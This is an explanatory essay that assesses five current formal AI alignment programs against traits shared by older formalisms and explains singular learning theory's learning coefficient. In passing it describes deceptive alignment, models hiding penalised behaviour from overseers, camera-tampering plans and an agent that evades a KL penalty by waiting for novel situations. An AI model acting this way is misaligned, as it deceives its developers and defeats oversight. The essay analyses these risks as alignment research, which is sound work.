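# Prospects of Current Formal AI Alignment Programs, Judged by What Past Survivors Had in Common

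## What a formal alignment program is and what counts as surviving

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act as the people who build and use them intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Most alignment researchers experiment on existing models, repeatedly changing the training and measuring the behaviour. A smaller number try to make parts of the problem mathematical, with definitions precise enough to support theorems or with algorithms whose output someone can check. Most earlier mathematical efforts faded, and people who have looked back at them have proposed traits that the survivors shared, such as contact with experiment. Five mathematical programs are active in late 2026. How well those traits can forecast which of the five will pay off depends on what the programs are and what "survived" means.

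### How a network learns

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and the biggest models have trillions of them. To train a network, developers choose a body of data and a loss, which is a formula that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a language model, the loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so a confident wrong guess produces a large loss. Gradient descent then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times.

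For example, a network with one weight, w, might compute w·x and be trained on a single example, in which the input 2 should give 6. The squared-error loss is (2w − 6)². At a starting weight of 1, the loss is 16 and its slope is −16. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from the weight raises it to 1.8 and lowers the loss to 5.76. Further steps bring the weight close to 3.

Chatbots and software agents go through a further stage called reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's behaviour and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

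In both stages, the score covers only behaviour that occurred in training. If the toy network has a second weight, so that it computes a·x + b, the single example no longer determines the weights. Setting a = 3 and b = 0 gives zero loss, and so does a = 0 and b = 6, but on the input 10 the first gives 30 and the second gives 6. Real training data are vast and rule out most silly settings, but a network with trillions of weights still has many settings that agree on the training data and differ on other inputs.

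### Deceptive alignment

The worst version of this gap is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while its developers are training or testing it. In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, described how training could produce such a model. Suppose gradient descent happens to find a capable model whose behaviour serves some ambitious long-term goal. Doing well in evaluations leads to wide deployment, which serves the goal, so the model would behave impeccably in every evaluation it could recognise. Training would then reinforce the model as it was, and more training might make it more capable without correcting the goal. Christiano thinks current systems already recognise evaluations.

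He also describes a simpler failure, in which a model pursues reward. If developers penalise its bad behaviour, it may learn to avoid the penalty while keeping the behaviour, and a very powerful system could do this by stopping people from finding out. Christiano thinks it quite possible that training will end in one of these outcomes, but he says nobody knows whether scaling up current methods would make models seek reward robustly. He argues from how training works, reports no experiment of his own, and was recruiting for ARC when he wrote the post.

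### Prior and posterior

Several of the five programs use Bayesian probability to describe learning. A learner's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to its hypotheses before it sees data, and its posterior is the set it holds afterwards.

Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 80% of the time, with prior probabilities of 90% and 10%. Five tosses all come up heads. The probability of this is 1/32, or about 0.031, for a fair coin and 0.8⁵, or about 0.328, for a weighted one. Multiplying each figure by its prior gives 0.028 and 0.033, and rescaling these to add to one gives a posterior of 46% fair and 54% weighted.

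The same calculation works for a network if each possible setting of the weights is treated as a hypothesis about the data. Gradient descent does not do this calculation. It ends at one setting, and how much the Bayesian calculation reveals about that setting is an open question in singular learning theory. The coin example also has a weakness that infra-Bayesianism tries to address. The two posteriors add to 100% even if the coin is a third kind that the learner never listed.

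### Why people want a formal program

A formal alignment program is a sustained research effort that tries to solve part of AI alignment with definitions, theorems or algorithms that have provable or checkable properties. An algorithm without a theorem qualifies if someone can compare its output with a measurement. Some writers use "formal alignment" only for the plan of writing down a mathematical goal that would be safe to pursue and then building an AI that pursues it. Few of the programs below attempt that.

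The main argument for formal work is that a model's behaviour on tests does not establish how it will behave elsewhere. Christiano gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Researchers can measure its success rate on randomly generated maths problems, but they cannot derive that rate from its weights. Without knowing why a model works, they also cannot know which changes in its inputs would make it fail. A derivation could in principle cover inputs that no one has tested.

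How much this matters depends on whether ordinary methods will fail. Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing techniques for alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By that estimate they will probably hold, and he presents ARC's work as a backup plan. Most of the field relies on the ordinary methods. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) put the number of people who adjust models by optimising their outputs at more than 500. It summarised the reasoning behind that work as a series of assumptions, including that progress is smooth and that a model would find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt. Deceptive alignment is a concern to the extent that those assumptions are wrong.

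The formal route itself is also open to objection, because a proof concerns only the objects in it, and somebody has to establish that those objects match the world. Nora Ammann, who directs a British program of this kind, accepts the point in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), writing that as machines take over the proving, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people must then audit carefully. Formal methods can shrink the part of a system that people have to take on trust, but they do not remove it.

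### The five programs and who runs them

Sumio Watanabe founded singular learning theory, a mathematical subject that relates the geometry of a network's loss to what the network learns and how complex the result is. Timaeus, a research organisation that launched in October 2023, applies the theory to alignment, following an agenda that the mathematician Daniel Murfet established.

Heuristic arguments are reasoned estimates of what a computation will do, based on its structure, without a full proof and without running it on samples. ARC develops them. Christiano founded ARC in 2021, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account. He returned in August 2026 as executive director, with Jacob Hilton as vice-president of research.

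Natural latents are John Wentworth and David Lorell's answer to the question of when one agent's concepts must be expressible in those of another agent that predicts the world equally well. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that certain conditions guarantee this. The idea is part of the wider work on "natural abstractions", which is older, since the critiques of it that Arb Research lists go back to 2023.

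Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, extends Bayesian learning to cases where none of the learner's hypotheses is true. It is part of Kosoy's broader "learning-theoretic agenda". According to the references in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), the first posts on it date from August and September 2020.

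Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that it meets a formal safety specification, relative to a formal model of its surroundings. David Dalrymple and co-authors defined it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), and the UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA) has pursued it through a program since mid-2024. The program has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

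Dalrymple led ARIA's program for almost three years and then handed it to Ammann (ARIA, 2026). Dalrymple remains as technical advisor.

These are small efforts. Arb Research estimated the full-time staff of each line of work in 2025, but it spent only about two hours on each entry and says it is not expert in nearly all of them, so the figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

| Program | Arb Research's heading | Estimated full-time staff | Funders it lists |
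|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability | 10–50 | Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds |
| Heuristic arguments | Heuristic explanations | 1–10 | none listed |
| Natural latents | Natural abstractions | 1–10 | none listed |
| Infra-Bayesianism | The learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving |
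| Guaranteed-safe AI | Guaranteed-safe AI | 10–100 | Manifund, ARIA, Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Mila/CIFAR |

Some headings cover more than the program listed beside them. For example, the entry on learning dynamics includes papers by people with no tie to Timaeus.

The programs also share people and money. Dalrymple was an advisor to Timaeus when it launched, and Appel and Kosoy thank ARIA, among other funders, in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). Ammann wants ARIA's modelling language to handle uncertainty that no single probability can express, which is infra-Bayesianism's subject. The five programs are therefore not fully independent, and a success or failure in one is weak evidence about the others.

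### Three things "survived" can mean

People who say that a formalism survived may mean only that its proofs are correct and nobody has withdrawn them. Correct theorems are worth having, but they don't distinguish programs that lasted from those that faded, because a proof stays correct whether or not anyone reads it, and abandoned programs leave correct theorems behind too.

In a more demanding sense, a program survives if people other than its originators go on using its formalism, in research or in building AI systems. This is the minimum for survival proper. Use means deriving or computing something with the formalism, so a citation in a list of related work does not count.

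The claim at issue is that singular learning theory helps with alignment. Murfet and Timaeus make that claim, so the use that counts for it is use by people outside their circle. Timaeus's own work doesn't count, even though Watanabe originated the theory and the theory had survived before Timaeus published anything.

Outside use is also harder to judge when a program's founders invite or fund it. ARC has set up a public contest with the platform AIcrowd, in which entrants try to beat ARC's algorithms for estimating the behaviour of small random networks. Outsiders who enter are using ARC's problem, and perhaps its methods, at ARC's invitation. ARIA likewise pays the teams that apply its tools. Such use may stop when the prize or grant does, and it is weaker evidence of survival than use by someone who had other options and no incentive from the founders. Ammann herself expects the most important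 applications to come from others after the program ends.

A program reaches the highest grade of survival when developers change how they build systems because of its formalism. The evidence would be a training run, release decision or deployed product that came out differently as a result. All the programs hope for something like this, and some have described it concretely. ARC wants to explain why a model does well in training, use the explanation to predict how the model will behave elsewhere, and use the prediction to define a better loss. A developer training on that loss would be the clearest case. Timaeus said in early 2025 that it would concentrate on techniques that could affect the safety of current and near-future frontier models. ARIA originally wanted a consensus that powerful AI should reach users only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against formal guarantees.

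A company could adopt a tool because it is cheap or improves performance, so adoption would not show that the formalism made anything safer.

### Why a verdict needs a date

ARIA's program shows how quickly an undated verdict can become outdated. Under its early 2024 thesis, ARIA aimed to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for the gatekeeper. By November 2025, the program was changing course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple attributed the change to the speed of AI progress. ARIA moved £18 million set aside for fine-tuning models into general tools for modelling and verification, and cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems such as supply chains. In its new thesis of May 2026, ARIA puts cybersecurity first and concedes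 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

Whether the program has survived depends on the date and on which part of it you consider. In early 2025 the question had hardly arisen. As of October 2026, the program still has its money, its team and much of its mathematics, but one of its original aims is largely gone. ARIA's funding is due to run out at the end of 2027, and only after that will it be clear whether people use the tools without being paid to.

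Timaeus, by contrast, has grown. It began with a $142,000 grant and a research sprint to test its assumptions. It said the strongest critique it knew was that sudden transitions in training might be too rare, or of the wrong kind, to help with alignment. In its first progress report, Timaeus (2024) still described its task as laying foundations. By January 2026 it had hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London and was hiring engineers and scientists. This growth does not count as survival, because staff are not outside users, but a judgement made in its first months would have rested on almost no evidence.

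The programs' different ages also complicate comparison. Infra-Bayesianism has had six years to attract outside users, while guaranteed-safe AI has had little more than two as a named program. If neither had any outside users in October 2026, that would be stronger evidence against infra-Bayesianism, but it would not be conclusive, because a theory can take a long time to find users. Watanabe published his book on singular learning theory in 2009, fourteen years before Timaeus was founded to apply it to alignment.

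## The proposed survival traits and how to check them

A theory can go unused for fourteen years, so anyone choosing between programs today needs earlier evidence. Survival traits, the traits that past survivors are said to share, are an attempt to provide it. There is no standard list, but the three main candidates are empirical contact, modest scope and closeness to real training. A formalism has empirical contact if someone has compared one of its predictions with a measurement that could have proved it wrong. It has modest scope if it is meant to settle one bounded question and its partial results keep their value when the larger plan fails. It is close to real training if it deals with the weights, loss, data and optimiser used in practice. Two further candidates are users outside the founding group and an early signal of failure, meaning a result that would soon show the founders that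 their idea is not working.

### Four older formalisms

The traits generalise from a few cases. The best documented is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was among the first to work on catastrophic risk from AI. Theorists often model an ideal agent as one that picks the action with the highest expected score, but the top-scoring action is often one whose score is wrong. A quantilizer, as described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), instead starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. It ranks these by expected score and picks at random from the top slice.

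A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10% of a trusted distribution of actions, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under that distribution. If the distribution comes from a human who would do something disastrous once in 10,000 choices, the quantilizer does it at most once in 1,000. Taylor proved more generally that the expected cost is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. She also showed that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the guarantee depends on having a trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to drawing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where such distributions would come from.

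Outsiders took up the idea. Tom Everitt and colleagues analysed it for agents that make many decisions in a row, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested it on a driving task, a hopping robot and a pinball game, giving the agents a flawed score in the first two and penalising a known exploit in the third. In all three, quantilizers beat agents that simply maximised the score. They clearly beat plain imitation of human players only on the hopping robot, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. In theory, quantilization should have done best at pinball, the only task where its guarantee applied, but it did best on the hopping robot. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" overstates the results.

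Developers of language models adopted a similar limit. When they fine-tune a model on human feedback, they often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the new model and the original. KL divergence is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, call quantilization "closely related" to this practice, but they cite a separate line of papers for the penalty and don't suggest that its inventors got it from Taylor.

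The quantilizer's limit is also stricter than the KL penalty's. A 0.1-quantilizer makes any action at most ten times more likely, which keeps the KL divergence to at most ln 10, or about 2.3. A limit of 2.3 on the KL divergence alone would let a model raise one action's probability from one in a million to one in ten. That adds only about 1.06 to the divergence, because the divergence averages over everything the model does. The quantilizer would hold the same action to one in 100,000. The difference matters if that action has an enormous and mistaken reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the KL penalty fails to help when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are not rare enough to ignore.

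Neither limit is firmly established in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent models omit the KL penalty. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), concludes that making agents optimise less strongly would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

AI safety via debate has fared better. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. Its theory comes from computational complexity, and the original paper included a small experiment with an image classifier. Arb Research's list of work from 2025 includes a new debate protocol by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Irving, and several papers by people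 not involved in the original, such as one by Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Yongbin Li on using debate to help weaker systems supervise stronger ones.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, addresses how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. Their algorithm treats the probabilities as prices, set so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The result is admirable as mathematics, but the algorithm is far too slow for practical use and has had little uptake.

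In their 2013 work on tiling agents, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an agent that acts only on what it can prove and is to build a successor that reasons the same way. To approve the successor, the agent must prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a consistent proof system cannot prove this about itself, so in the simplest designs each generation has to use a weaker system than the last. MIRI found partial ways around this and later moved on to other work.

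### Who argues for each trait

Vanessa Kosoy advocates empirical contact, though her own work is highly abstract. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she told Will Petillo that experiments should give theorists new phenomena to explain, and that theorists should tell experimenters which questions are interesting. She thinks singular learning theory does this better than her own research or MIRI's, and she hopes to set up an experimental group. But she doesn't think theorists have to wait for data, because algorithms are mathematical objects that people can study without measuring anything.

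Christiano wants theory to come before experiments. In *My research methodology*, written around 2021, he describes alternating between inventing a training method and inventing a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. For example, an AI might be trained to choose plans whose predicted video footage looks good to human judges, and then find a plan that secretly tampers with the cameras. Christiano drops the method because he can't rule this story out, even without evidence that it would happen, and looks for another. Experiments later measure how much overhead the surviving method adds, and he expects that applied work to take far more effort than the theory. He also gives roughly even odds that no big theoretical insight is coming and that empirical work is all that matters.

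He is more committed to staying close to real training. He rejects any method that would leave its users unable to compete with ordinary machine learning, and in *Returning to ARC* he says that his 2016 guess at what powerful AI would look like describes 2026 well. Kosoy disagrees about this trait. She doesn't focus on deep learning because nobody has a good mathematical theory of it, and she points out that the dangerous systems may use different algorithms. She also wants a theory of agents that covers humans. If someone works out a theory of deep learning, she hopes to connect it to hers.

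No theorist is an obvious advocate of modest scope. Christiano comes closest with his idea of a consolation prize. If no training method survives the worst case, he expects the search to at least turn up a specific hard case and some explanation of why it is hard, much as complexity theorists have learned why P versus NP resists proof. This is an argument for making partial results worth having, which is half of the trait.

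*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by an ARC researcher in a personal capacity, gives the best argument that ARC's work could attract outside users. ARC's main conjecture is that some method of estimating a network's behaviour from its weights always does at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. He says this splits neatly into problems for academics in different fields, each working on the kind of function they know best. He also says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find the structure in a trained network and feed it to an estimator, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". Christiano calls ARC's agenda a falsifiable technical bet and thinks that, if it fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6–12 months.

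All of these are arguments about how to do research well. None of them compares formalisms that lasted with formalisms that didn't.

### The tests

Each trait needs a definition strict enough that two readers would usually give the same score. The grades below are new, and none of the people mentioned above has endorsed them.

| Trait | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical contact | Nobody has compared a prediction with a measurement | Someone has, on a toy system built for the purpose | Someone has, on a system built for other purposes, such as a network trained on real data | As for 2, and the founders published the prediction before the measurement |
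| Modest scope | Results matter only if the whole plan works | The founders have posed a bounded question but not settled it | They have settled one, and claim that such answers will add up to a larger solution | The formalism claims only the bounded question, and settles it |
| Closeness to real training | Weights, loss (or reward), data and optimiser are all absent | One or two appear | Three appear | All four appear |
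| Outside users | None | Outsiders use it only alongside the founders, or at their invitation or expense | At least one independent group has derived or computed something with it | Developers have used it in a system they trained or released |
| Early signal of failure | The founders have named no finding that would count against the idea | They have named one, with no date | They have named a measurable one, with a date | The date has passed and they have reported the outcome |

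A scorer should fix a date, use only work published by then, name the evidence for each grade and choose the lower grade when in doubt. The founding group includes the founders' employees and regular co-authors. An object counts for closeness only if it appears in a theorem or algorithm, so mentioning neural networks in an introduction is not enough. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), for example, would not count as a use of quantilization, because it only lists quantilizers among the alternatives to its own method of stopping an agent from exploiting its reward. The scorer should not add the five grades together, because some of the traits overlap.

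Here are the four older cases, scored as of October 2026.

| Formalism | Empirical contact | Modest scope | Closeness | Outside users | Early signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilization | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Debate | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Logical induction | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tiling agents | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Some of these scores are judgement calls. Quantilization gets 1 for closeness because it uses a reward and, in Carey's version, human demonstrations. Debate also gets 1 because a developer could train on its reward, although its theorems are about ideal players. Tiling agents gets credit for an early signal because its own researchers published the obstacle. MIRI and people who worked with it did most of the research on both tiling agents and logical induction, so each program gets 1 for outside users.

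### Why the pattern is weaker than it looks

Empirical contact, closeness and outside users separate debate and quantilization from the other two. An early signal doesn't, and neither does modest scope, since logical induction scores as high on it as quantilization does. There are only four cases, all picked because people in the field remember them, so this pattern could easily be chance.

The traits that do separate the cases also overlap most with the definition of survival. Outside use is the minimum requirement for survival, so using it as a predictor can only show that early users tend to be followed by more users. Closeness to real training has a similar problem with the highest grade of survival, a change in how developers build their systems. Developers can add a penalty on the reward directly to a training run, but someone would first have to translate a theorem about proof systems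 into weights and losses. Some of the link between closeness and that grade of survival is therefore built into the definitions. A fairer test is whether closeness predicts outside use in research, which doesn't require a training run.

Quantilization's empirical contact was partly a result of its survival. In 2015 it had a proof but no experiment that MIRI thought worth announcing, and the experiments came later, from people who had already taken up the idea. Someone who scored quantilization at the end of 2015 and logical induction when it appeared in 2016 would have given each a 3 for modest scope and a 0 for both empirical contact and outside users. The only helpful difference might have been a single grade for closeness. A proper test of the traits would grade each formalism on what was public in its first year or two, then check who was using it much later.

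Logical induction also shows that the traits don't measure quality. It uses a precise criterion and a proof to settle a question that had looked hopelessly vague. Mathematically, it is better work than many formalisms with more users. Its subject also had influence that a count of users misses. Kosoy told Petillo that she arrived at infra-Bayesianism by thinking about uncertainty over logical statements, which is the problem logical induction addresses. A low score is at most a reason to expect few users.

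Money and timing could produce the same pattern even if the traits had no effect. Arb Research groups debate with approaches that use existing models to improve and align others, and lists "most of the industry" as the funder of that group. AI companies have an interest in methods they can apply to their own models, so a program's closeness to existing models may attract money, which may then produce the papers. Timing may have hurt work on tiling agents. MIRI did most of its mathematical work before large language models took off, and according to Kosoy it turned to outreach and policy because its leaders thought too little time remained to develop the theory. That decision would have ended even a promising line of work. Arb Research also acknowledges that it mostly captures work that is easy to write up as a paper, so an unfashionable program may look less active in its survey than it is.

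### Does modest scope reward the wrong problems?

The most serious objection is that the traits favour problems that are easy to make progress on. A theory of something measurable in today's models will soon have experiments, finished results and users. If the main danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet, that success may have little to do with the danger. Kosoy similarly argues that researchers can fit a trend to data from existing models and miss a sudden change further on, and that by the time the trend breaks it may be too late to revise the theory.

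The KL penalty shows how this could happen. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that seeks reward but is penalised for deviating from a model trained to imitate trusted humans. In an unprecedented situation, the imitator is uncertain what the humans would do, so it must assign some probability to actions they would never take. If it learns in an ideal Bayesian way and favours simple explanations, it will give more of that probability to simple behaviour, and "get as much reward as possible" is simple to describe. The agent can therefore wait for something new to happen and then switch to near-maximal reward-seeking with only a small increase in KL divergence.

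Cohen and colleagues prove that this penalty depends on how hard the new event and the goal are to describe, and that extra training data for the imitator barely raises it. In an experiment with the language model Mixtral 8x7B, the fine-tuned agent exploited the fact that the imitator still gave simple behaviour some probability. The researchers call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say today's systems are too weak to show the full failure. If they are right, the method related to quantilization that developers adopted is least reliable when people would most need it.

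Christiano's case for ARC is an argument against modest scope. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals, and thinks its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He considers this small reduction in a very large risk an exceptional opportunity. A funder who chose programs by their chance of survival would probably not fund ARC.

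A bounded question can still be hard. In the discussion under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, a commenter who appears to be Kosoy describes making as many simplifying assumptions as necessary, provided that some of the core difficulty remains, and agrees that the next step is to remove those assumptions. Christiano similarly defends solving toy cases as a necessary step, because he doubts that a technique that fails on simple kinds of reasoning will work on complicated ones. A program that works this way can address the central problem and still produce finished pieces of work that survive if the larger plan fails.

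I think this reply answers the charge that modest scope is bound to reward triviality, but it assumes the theorist has correctly identified the core difficulty. The people who worked on tiling agents believed they had isolated something essential about self-modifying systems, and they may yet turn out to be right. None of the five grades measures whether a program has found the core difficulty, so a scorer who cares about importance has to judge it separately. Two careful scorers could agree on every grade in the table and still disagree about which program deserves funding.

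## How singular learning theory measures the complexity of a trained network

Singular learning theory measures the complexity of a trained network by how freely its weights can move before the loss rises. The more freely they can move, the simpler the network. An ideal Bayesian learner trades this simplicity against accuracy, and researchers can estimate this complexity for a real network. The measure does not show which of the many weight settings that fit the training data will behave well elsewhere.

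### Why classical statistics fails for neural networks

Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight w1 and then by a weight w2, so it computes w2·w1·x. If the right answer is 6x, every pair of weights whose product is 6 fits perfectly, such as 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. These pairs form a curve, and more data will never narrow it to a point, because every pair on it computes the same function.

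Larger networks have this freedom in many more directions. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. Halving the weights that enter such a neuron and doubling those that leave it doesn't change the network's output. Murfet tells Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that he finds this symmetry fairly boring, because it exists throughout the space of weights. He cares more that different solutions have different amounts of freedom. For example, if a solution doesn't use some neuron, so that the weights leaving it are zero, the weights entering it can take any value.

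Classical statistics assumes that models are regular, meaning that different parameters always give different probability distributions and any small change in the parameters changes the distribution at a measurable rate (the Fisher information matrix is positive definite). Near the best setting of a regular model, the loss is shaped like a bowl, and the posterior narrows to a bell curve around the bottom as data come in. Any other model is singular. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) counts neural networks as singular, along with most models that have layers or hidden variables.

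The Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for comparing models, penalises complexity by adding (d/2)·log n to the total loss, where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points and log is the natural logarithm. Its derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped around its minimum. In a network with a billion weights, the formula counts every weight as if each had a separate effect, which generally makes the penalty too large for a singular model.

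### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's theory replaces d/2 with a number called the learning coefficient, written λ. It is easiest to define in terms of volume. Among weights picked at random from the allowed region, the share whose loss is within e of the minimum shrinks like e to the power λ as e approaches zero, up to a logarithmic factor. That factor is (−log e) to the power m − 1, where m is a whole number called the multiplicity, so it disappears when m is 1.

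Two losses on the unit square, where both weights lie between 0 and 1, show the difference. Take e = 0.0001.

For the bowl, w1² + w2², the low-loss weights fill a quarter circle of radius 0.01. Its area is 0.0001 × π/4, or about 0.00008. The area is proportional to e, so λ is 1. That is half the number of weights, as in classical statistics.

The cross, (w1·w2)², is zero wherever either weight is zero. It is the loss of the two-weight network above when the right answer is always zero and the inputs have an average square of 1. The low-loss weights are those whose product is below 0.01, and they form a strip along two edges of the square. Their area is 0.01 × (1 + log 100), or about 0.056, roughly 700 times the area for the bowl. For any small e, the area is √e × (1 + ½·log(1/e)), so λ is 1/2 and m is 2.

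Lowering e to 0.000001 cuts the bowl's share by a factor of 100 and the cross's by a factor of only about 7. The cross has the lower coefficient, and a larger share of its parameters have a loss below e.

Murfet tells Filan that if the loss near some setting looks like a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares. With ten weights and eight squares, two directions are free and λ is 4 instead of 5. This rule doesn't apply to the cross, which is not a sum of squares. *The Local Learning Coefficient* by Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) gives the example w1²·w2⁴, for which λ is only 1/4. Exact values for harder cases require resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry that changes coordinates until the loss becomes a product of powers. Mathematicians have done this for only a few kinds of model.

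### Free energy and the price of complexity

The learning coefficient matters to a Bayesian learner because it appears in the free energy. To get the free energy, average the probability that the weights give to the data over all weights, as the prior distributes them, and take the negative logarithm. Lower free energy means a better explanation of the data. For large n, it is approximately

F ≈ n·L + λ·log n

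where L is the lowest loss available.

The formula follows from the volume definition. A setting with the minimum loss L gives the n data points a probability of e^(−n·L). Settings whose loss is higher by much more than 1/n give the data a much smaller probability, so they add almost nothing to the average. The settings within about 1/n of the minimum make up about (1/n)^λ of the volume. Multiplying this share by e^(−n·L) and taking the negative logarithm gives n·L + λ·log n. The logarithmic factor in the volume also contributes −(m − 1)·log log n, which grows so slowly that researchers often drop it.

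The formula also works for separate regions of the same network's weights. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, use it to compare solutions, since the region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior. Suppose one region contains a simple solution and another contains a solution that is more accurate but has a higher coefficient. The accurate region wins when n times the gap in loss exceeds log n times the gap in coefficient. Rearranged, the condition is

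n / log n > (gap in λ) / (gap in loss)

If the gap in loss is 0.001 and the gap in λ is 5, the right-hand side is 5,000, and an abrupt switch comes near 54,500 data points. The two-term formula gives odds of about 60 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 50,000 points, and about 150 to 1 in favour of the accurate one at 60,000. Chen and colleagues call such a jump a Bayesian phase transition.

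The formula leaves out terms that stay roughly constant as n grows, and these can move the switch. If they add 5 to the free energy of the accurate region, the switch moves to about 60,000 points. Murfet acknowledges that unknown smaller terms could in principle prevent the predicted transitions in real systems.

Chen and colleagues calculated exact coefficients for a small network that compresses six features into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct the features. One solution arranges five of the features as a regular pentagon, with a loss of 0.06874 and a coefficient of 7. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with a loss of 0.04819 and a coefficient of 8.5. The hexagon pins down two weights and a bias (a constant that the network adds) that the pentagon leaves free, and each of the three adds half a unit to the coefficient. A variant of the pentagon has the same coefficient as the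 hexagon but a higher loss, 0.06180, so by the two-term formula it should never hold most of the posterior.

All this describes an ideal Bayesian learner, not gradient descent.

### The local learning coefficient

Watanabe's coefficient describes a whole model at its best settings, but studying one trained network requires a number for the weights that training found. Lau and colleagues, two of whom worked at Timaeus, define the local learning coefficient (LLC) for this purpose. Its definition is the same as that of Watanabe's coefficient, except that the volume covers only a small ball around the trained weights and the loss at those weights serves as the minimum. The trained weights must therefore be at a local minimum, where no point in the ball has a lower loss.

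When the multiplicity is 1, the LLC is also roughly the number of extra bits needed to locate a good setting each time the tolerated error halves. By this measure, each halving takes 7 more bits for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon.

Lau and colleagues prove that smoothly relabelling the weights leaves the LLC unchanged, which covers the halving and doubling of weights around a ReLU neuron. Some older measures of how flat the loss is near a solution can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, just because one has its weights rescaled.

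The LLC measures complexity relative to a particular model, and this can differ from complexity in the ordinary sense. Lau and colleagues construct a model that computes w⁸·f1 + (1 − w⁸)·f2, where w is a single weight between 0 and 1, f1 returns its input unchanged, and f2 is a random lookup table. The lookup table has an LLC of 1/16 and f1 has an LLC of 1/2, so by this measure the lookup table is simpler. This is because the loss barely changes as w moves away from 0, where the model computes f2, but rises steeply as w moves away from 1. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and suspect that in neural networks the LLC may match a more general kind of simplicity, but they have not proved it. A low LLC therefore doesn't guarantee that a person could understand a network, and it doesn't show that the network is safe.

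### How to estimate the LLC

Researchers cannot directly measure volumes in a space with millions of dimensions, so the estimator uses average excess loss instead. If the volume of weight settings with excess loss up to t grows like t^λ, the average excess loss over the posterior is about λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. A researcher can therefore estimate λ by drawing samples from the posterior near the trained weights, averaging their excess loss and multiplying by n.

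In practice, the samples come from a flattened posterior, in which the probability of the data is raised to a power β, the inverse temperature. The average excess loss is then about λ/(n·β). Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. The procedure has six steps:

1. Start at the trained weights and record their loss.
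2. Set β to 1/log n. For a million data points, this is about 0.072.
3. Take a small random batch of data, compute the gradient of the loss and move the weights slightly downhill, with the gradient scaled by n·β.
4. In the same move, pull the weights back towards the starting point with a strength γ, and add random noise whose variance equals the step size.
5. Repeat this thousands of times, throw away the early part of the run, before the loss has levelled off, and average the loss over the rest.
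6. Subtract the loss at the starting point and multiply by n/log n.

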